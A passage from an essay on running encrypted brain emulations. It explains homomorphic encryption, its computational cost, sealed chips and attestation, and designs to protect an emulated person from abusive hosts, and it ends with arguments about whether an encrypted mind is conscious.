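- He adds them and gets 1,219. Dividing by 101 leaves 7, which is 3 + 4.
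- He multiplies them and gets 361,390. Dividing by 101 leaves 12, which is 3 × 4.

The stranger has done both calculations without learning the inputs or the answers. The method works as long as the true answer is below 101.

Adding, subtracting and multiplying are enough to run any program that takes a fixed number of steps, because any such program can be built from the logical operations "and", "not" and "or". If x and y are each 0 or 1, "x and y" is xy, "not x" is 1 − x, and "x or y" is 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y).

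The toy scheme is easy to break, because anyone who collects a few hidden zeros can find the key as their common factor. Secure schemes, which Craig Gentry first showed how to build in 2009, add a small random error to each hidden number. These errors grow during the calculation, so the computer has to refresh the numbers regularly, using a slow procedure called *bootstrapping*, before the errors make the answer unrecoverable.

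To run the woman this way, the company would encrypt the voltages of her neurons and the strengths of her synapses. The host's machine would do the additions and multiplications that advance her encrypted state by one time step, a tenth of a millisecond. It would use each result as the next input and eventually return the final state unread. Only someone with the key could find out what she had thought or felt.

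In standard schemes the machine needs the program in readable form, so an observer could tell that it was running a brain model. The observer could also identify the emulated person if her brain's wiring is part of the program, by comparing it with the company's registered fingerprint. If the programmers encrypt the wiring too, the machine can't send spikes directly to their targets and has to pass every signal through a shuffling circuit with hidden settings. For 170 trillion synapses, this circuit needs roughly 47 encrypted switches per synapse at every step, while the synapse's own arithmetic takes about eight operations. Hiding the person's identity would therefore take several times as much computation as hiding her experiences.

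### What the encryption costs

Computing on encrypted data can take thousands or even tens of thousands of times longer than ordinary computing on today's processors, according to an IEEE Spectrum report quoted in Slashdot's *Intel Demos Chip To Compute With Encrypted Data*. In *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a language model with 8 billion parameters on one H100 chip and took about 366 seconds to process an encrypted input of 128 tokens, or word fragments. The same chip should need 5 to 10 milliseconds without encryption, so encryption made the processing roughly 35,000 to 75,000 times slower.

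A factor of 10,000 therefore slightly understates the overhead of encryption. On a rough projection, the world will have about 40 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026.

| Version of the woman | H100-equivalents, unencrypted | Encrypted, at 10,000 times | Compared with world stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full emulation, middle estimate | 20,000 | 200 million | 5 times |
| Full emulation, every synapse updated at every step | 209,000 | 2.1 billion | 52 times |
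| Compact model, 10¹⁵ operations a second | 15 | 150,000 | 0.4% |

The second row is more realistic for a full emulation because an encrypted machine can't detect which neurons have fired, so it can't skip the idle synapses.

More chips wouldn't bring her up to normal speed either. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) describes an encrypted run of GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Each new token took 544 seconds and 1,072 refreshes, or about half a second per refresh including other work. On a smaller model, using two or four devices saved only a further 11 to 13 percent. If every step of the woman's emulation needed one refresh at that pace, a second of her life would take 83 minutes, however many chips the host owned. Running her in real time would then need a 5,000-fold speedup, or less if programmers could fit several steps between refreshes.

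Encrypted computation is getting faster quickly. The GPT-2 team started at 4,715 seconds per token, and Fan and colleagues' system is 4.5 times as fast as an earlier one on the same hardware. Intel has also built a dedicated chip, Heracles. Privacy Guides' *Intel's Fully Homomorphic Encryption Chip Could Revolutionize Privacy* (2026) reports that the chip ran seven key operations 1,074 to 5,547 times as fast as a conventional processor.

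Intel measured that gain by comparing Heracles with a conventional processor doing the same encrypted work. GPUs have already captured much of it, so it cannot be set directly against the slowdown in the Llama experiment. *Cachemir* (2026) reports that a GPU speeds up most of the basic encrypted operations by a factor of 100 to 1,000, and the Llama slowdown is what remained after that speedup. Encrypted data is also bulky. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that leading systems spend 71 to 85 percent of their running time moving data between storage and processors, which is a problem for a brain model that already strains ordinary memory.

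A 10,000-fold slowdown from encryption would delay emulation on a home computer by 13.3 doublings of computing capacity, which is 27 years if capacity doubles every two years and 53 if it doubles every four. An abuser with a readable scan file could therefore run it decades before he could run it encrypted. Until then, it would be more practical for him to run the emulation unencrypted and encrypt the drives.

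### Sealed chips

A *trusted execution environment* can hide an emulation with much less computation. It is a sealed part of a chip, designed so that the machine's owner cannot read or alter its contents. The chip decrypts data only there and encrypts whatever it sends to outside memory. The slowdown is often a few percent, though programs that pass a lot of data between chips, as a brain model would, tend to slow down more.

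The chip can also prove to a distant person which software it is running, which is called *attestation*:

1. The manufacturer puts a unique signing key in each chip and publishes the means to check its signatures.
2. When a program starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of its code.
3. The chip signs the fingerprint together with a fresh random number from the person asking, so that nobody can reuse an old answer.
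4. If the signature is genuine and the program is an approved one, that person sends the key that unlocks the scan file.

The security of homomorphic encryption depends on a mathematical problem that nobody knows how to solve quickly, while that of a sealed chip depends on its manufacturer, which could design it badly, lose its signing keys or obey a government order to sign a false statement. Researchers have broken some sealed-chip designs. The man also has the chip in his house and can spend years attacking it. He needs to succeed only once, because after extracting the woman's file in readable form he can run it on any machine.

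### Who is kept out

Encrypting an emulation hides it from everyone who lacks the key. If a company encrypts an emulated woman before running her on rented machines, the machines' owner can't read her thoughts or memories. If a man encrypts her with his own key, the police can't see what he is doing to her. An officer inspecting the two machines would see the same emulation program processing unreadable data.

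The man is in a weaker position than this suggests, because most abusers want to see what they are doing. To watch her face or hear her answer, he has to decrypt something, so he must keep a key where he can use it. Police could look for the key or try to make him hand it over, though they would face the same difficulties as with an encrypted drive. A host who destroyed the key could hide her perfectly, but he could never see or hear her again.

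Homomorphic encryption also protects her less than it seems to, because it hides data without stopping anyone from changing it. In the toy scheme, the stranger can add 5 to 710 and get 715, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 101. This turns a hidden 3 into a hidden 8 without his knowing either number. A host who knew where her pain neurons were in the file could likewise add current to them, without seeing any sign of her pain. He could also copy, pause and reset her, since none of that requires reading the file.

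A LessWrong commenter, Livengood, first thought that anyone able to run an encrypted computation could also put new data into it, then decided that this might depend on the scheme. Withholding the key for encrypting new data might prevent such tampering in some schemes, but it would not be enough in those that, like the toy scheme, let the host add a known number directly to encrypted data.

### Designs that might protect her without hiding abuse

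The most promising design uses attestation. The scanning facility would encrypt the woman's file while creating it, and her trustee would release the key only to sealed chips running an approved program. That program could cap the intensity of her pain, record every start and let her contact a lawyer. It could also send a public body a short report only on whether she showed signs of distress, and pause her if the host cut the connection. Neither the host nor the public body would learn what she was thinking.

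This assumes that nobody breaks any of the chips, that whoever approves the program is honest, and that the distress detector works on a mind nobody has studied before. It also assumes that no readable copy has ever leaked. If the employee in the example copied her file before the company encrypted it, the man can ignore the arrangement.

A guardian could hold the only key to an emulation's messages, so the host could carry them but not read them. If the messages stopped, the guardian would become suspicious. The guardian could also give the emulation a new password each day and ask for the previous one. If she didn't remember it, the host had probably reset her. But the host could still deliver honest messages from one instance while running another the guardian didn't know about.

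The woman might hold a key, such as a password the chip requires before any change to her brain. That works only if nobody can talk her into revealing it. A patient interrogator using the saved-state method described earlier might get it from her in about an hour, so the chip would also have to prevent anyone from loading her earlier states.

A right to stop oneself is possible even under homomorphic encryption. The program would calculate each step as

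new state = old state + s × change

where s is a hidden number, 1 while she wants to continue and 0 once she has chosen to stop. From then on, nothing in her changes. The machine goes on multiplying, and the host can't tell that she has gone. This assumes that he runs the program as written and doesn't go back to an earlier state in which s was still 1. If he does, she may have to make the same choice again and again. The switch should also pause her rather than erase her, since people in despair sometimes change their minds.

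An emulation that nobody could copy would end many of the problems in earlier sections. But any file can be copied, so the protection would have to come from a chip that never released the emulated person in usable form. She would then have no backup and would die with the chip, unless it could transfer her to another one, and a transfer could leave a copy on each chip. An emulation made from a scan is ordinary data, so the physical law against copying an unknown quantum state would not protect it.

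The most ambitious idea is a coercion-proof emulation, which would control its own experience so that the worst a hostile host could do would be to delete it. The design assumes that the emulation could switch off pain and still be the same person, that the host couldn't remove the switch, and that the host has no other way to coerce it. But the host could threaten the emulation's spouse or a copy of it. If the machine isn't sealed against tampering, programmers would have to protect the switch by scrambling the code so that nobody could work out how it functioned. Computer scientists proved in 2001 that no general method can do this perfectly for every program. Weaker methods exist, but they are far too slow for a brain emulation.

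### Whether an encrypted mind would be conscious

Running an emulated person under encryption matters morally only if she still feels something. Aaronson credits his former student Andy Drucker with the thought experiment that started the argument in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* Somebody homomorphically encrypts a simulation of your brain, runs it, and hides the only key in another galaxy. To everyone nearby, the computer appears to be turning one random string into another, and the question is whether it is producing your consciousness.

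jessicata (2025), in *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, argues that it probably is, starting from the assumption that an ordinary brain emulation can be conscious:

1. Encrypt the emulation and keep the key beside the computer. The encryption is now just one more layer of software, and conscious programs presumably survive other such layers.
2. Move the key a centimetre further away. It would be odd if that ended her experience and moving the key back restored it.
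3. Repeat until the key is a light year away.
4. Destroy the key. Her experience can't depend on an event so distant that no signal from it has reached her.

The argument for the first step is that work that requires thought can't be produced without thinking. A firm might encrypt its emulated workers and decrypt only their finished work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. But if that work included a thoughtful essay on consciousness, it would be strange to say that nobody had been thinking.

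The encrypted woman knows what she is thinking, but someone who knew every physical fact about the computer could not work it out in any practical amount of time. jessicata sees three possibilities. Facts about minds may be impractical to work out even from everything that is real, reality may have more computing power than physics does, or it may contain information that physics leaves out. jessicata favours one of the last two, both of which conflict with strict physicalism.

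This part is much less convincing. One commenter found the first option the most natural, because we never had reason to expect that knowing a brain's physical state would make its contents easy to calculate. An enormous number determines its factors even if no computer will ever find them, and the physics could determine her thoughts in the same way.

In *Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated*, posted in 2020, Wegloop and Vach use encryption to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. In a scheme like the toy one, the same hidden number can stand for different values under different keys. Suppose the keys are 3 and 5. The number 10 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3 and 0 when divided by 5, while 16 leaves 1 in both cases. Their product, 160, leaves 1 and 0, so one multiplication computes 1 × 1 under the first key and 1 × 0 under the second.

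In principle, somebody could prepare an entire encrypted input this way, so that decrypting the run with one key shows a person answering a question about her name, while decrypting it with another shows her watching a cat play with yarn. Wegloop and Vach argue that if simulating a person's behaviour produced that person's experience, the run would have to produce both of these quite different experiences. Yet it is the same computation on the same data, and its experience shouldn't depend on which key somebody uses afterwards. They conclude that a simulation's experiences, if it has any, will not generally resemble those of the person it imitates.

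The contradiction appears only if the run produces a single experience. Knowing a number's remainder when divided by 15 is equivalent to knowing its remainders when divided by 3 and by 5. The ciphertext is therefore two hidden messages written as one number, and each multiplication operates on both. A functionalist can say that the computer is running two people, much as one server can run two programs.

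Wegloop and Vach anticipate a reply of this kind. They say that if a computation produces every experience that anyone could read into it, a shaken box of sand would produce nearly all of them, since with enough freedom in choosing which grains to count you can find any result. But the sand matches only after somebody has picked the grains to fit, and it would give the wrong answer if the input had been different, whereas the encrypted run would still give the right one. Requiring the right response to other inputs therefore excludes the sand while still allowing the ciphertext to contain two people.

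Jessicata and Wegloop and Vach are all reluctant to let what later happens to the key determine what the computation feels. They disagree about whether decrypted behaviour shows what kind of experience produced it. Jessicata accepts that it does for a brain emulation, while Wegloop and Vach give up this premise to avoid the contradiction. Supposing that one computation contains two people would also avoid the contradiction, so encryption gives no strong new reason to think the woman feels nothing. Anyone who already doubts that a digital computer can be conscious will reject jessicata's argument before it reaches encryption. Aaronson explores one such view, that a conscious system must irreversibly amplify microscopic events, but he doesn't claim to know that it is true.

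Wegloop and Vach also argue that a simulation that appears to suffer and one that appears happy might be ethically equivalent, because neither necessarily feels the way it appears to. They add that this doesn't make running either one acceptable, and that it may sometimes be best to treat a simulated person as if those appearances were accurate.

### When nobody has the key

If the police find a machine running an encrypted emulation of a human brain and its operator has destroyed the key, nobody will ever be able to check whether the person inside is content or in agony.

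Some people would erase an encrypted emulation because the same hardware could run many more minds without encryption, and others could confirm that those minds were happy. They also argue that secrecy suggests mistreatment. Hosts who treat their emulations well can offer proof, so those who refuse are more likely to be hiding something, and each decent host who comes forward makes the rest look worse. This reasoning has some force if proof is easy to give and everyone knows how to give it. But a host may have destroyed the key to protect the emulation from thieves. She may also never have agreed to the secrecy, so killing her because her host looks guilty would punish the suspected victim.

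Pausing her is better, but without the key the pause could easily last forever. Aaronson's *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* recounts a scenario from the physicist Daniel Gottesman that suggests another option. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key used to encrypt new data, but not the decryption key. She uploads her brain, encrypts the emulation with the public key and runs it together with the emails. Inside the encryption, she can read them, but she can't feasibly bring what she learns back out, because that would amount to breaking the code.

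If the police had the public key and understood the file's layout, they could send in a helper program the same way. It could replace the man's input to the woman's senses with a quiet room, explain what had happened, and offer her the hidden switch. Nobody outside would learn what the helper found or what she chose, so the authorities would have to pay for an encrypted run without knowing whether anyone was still there.
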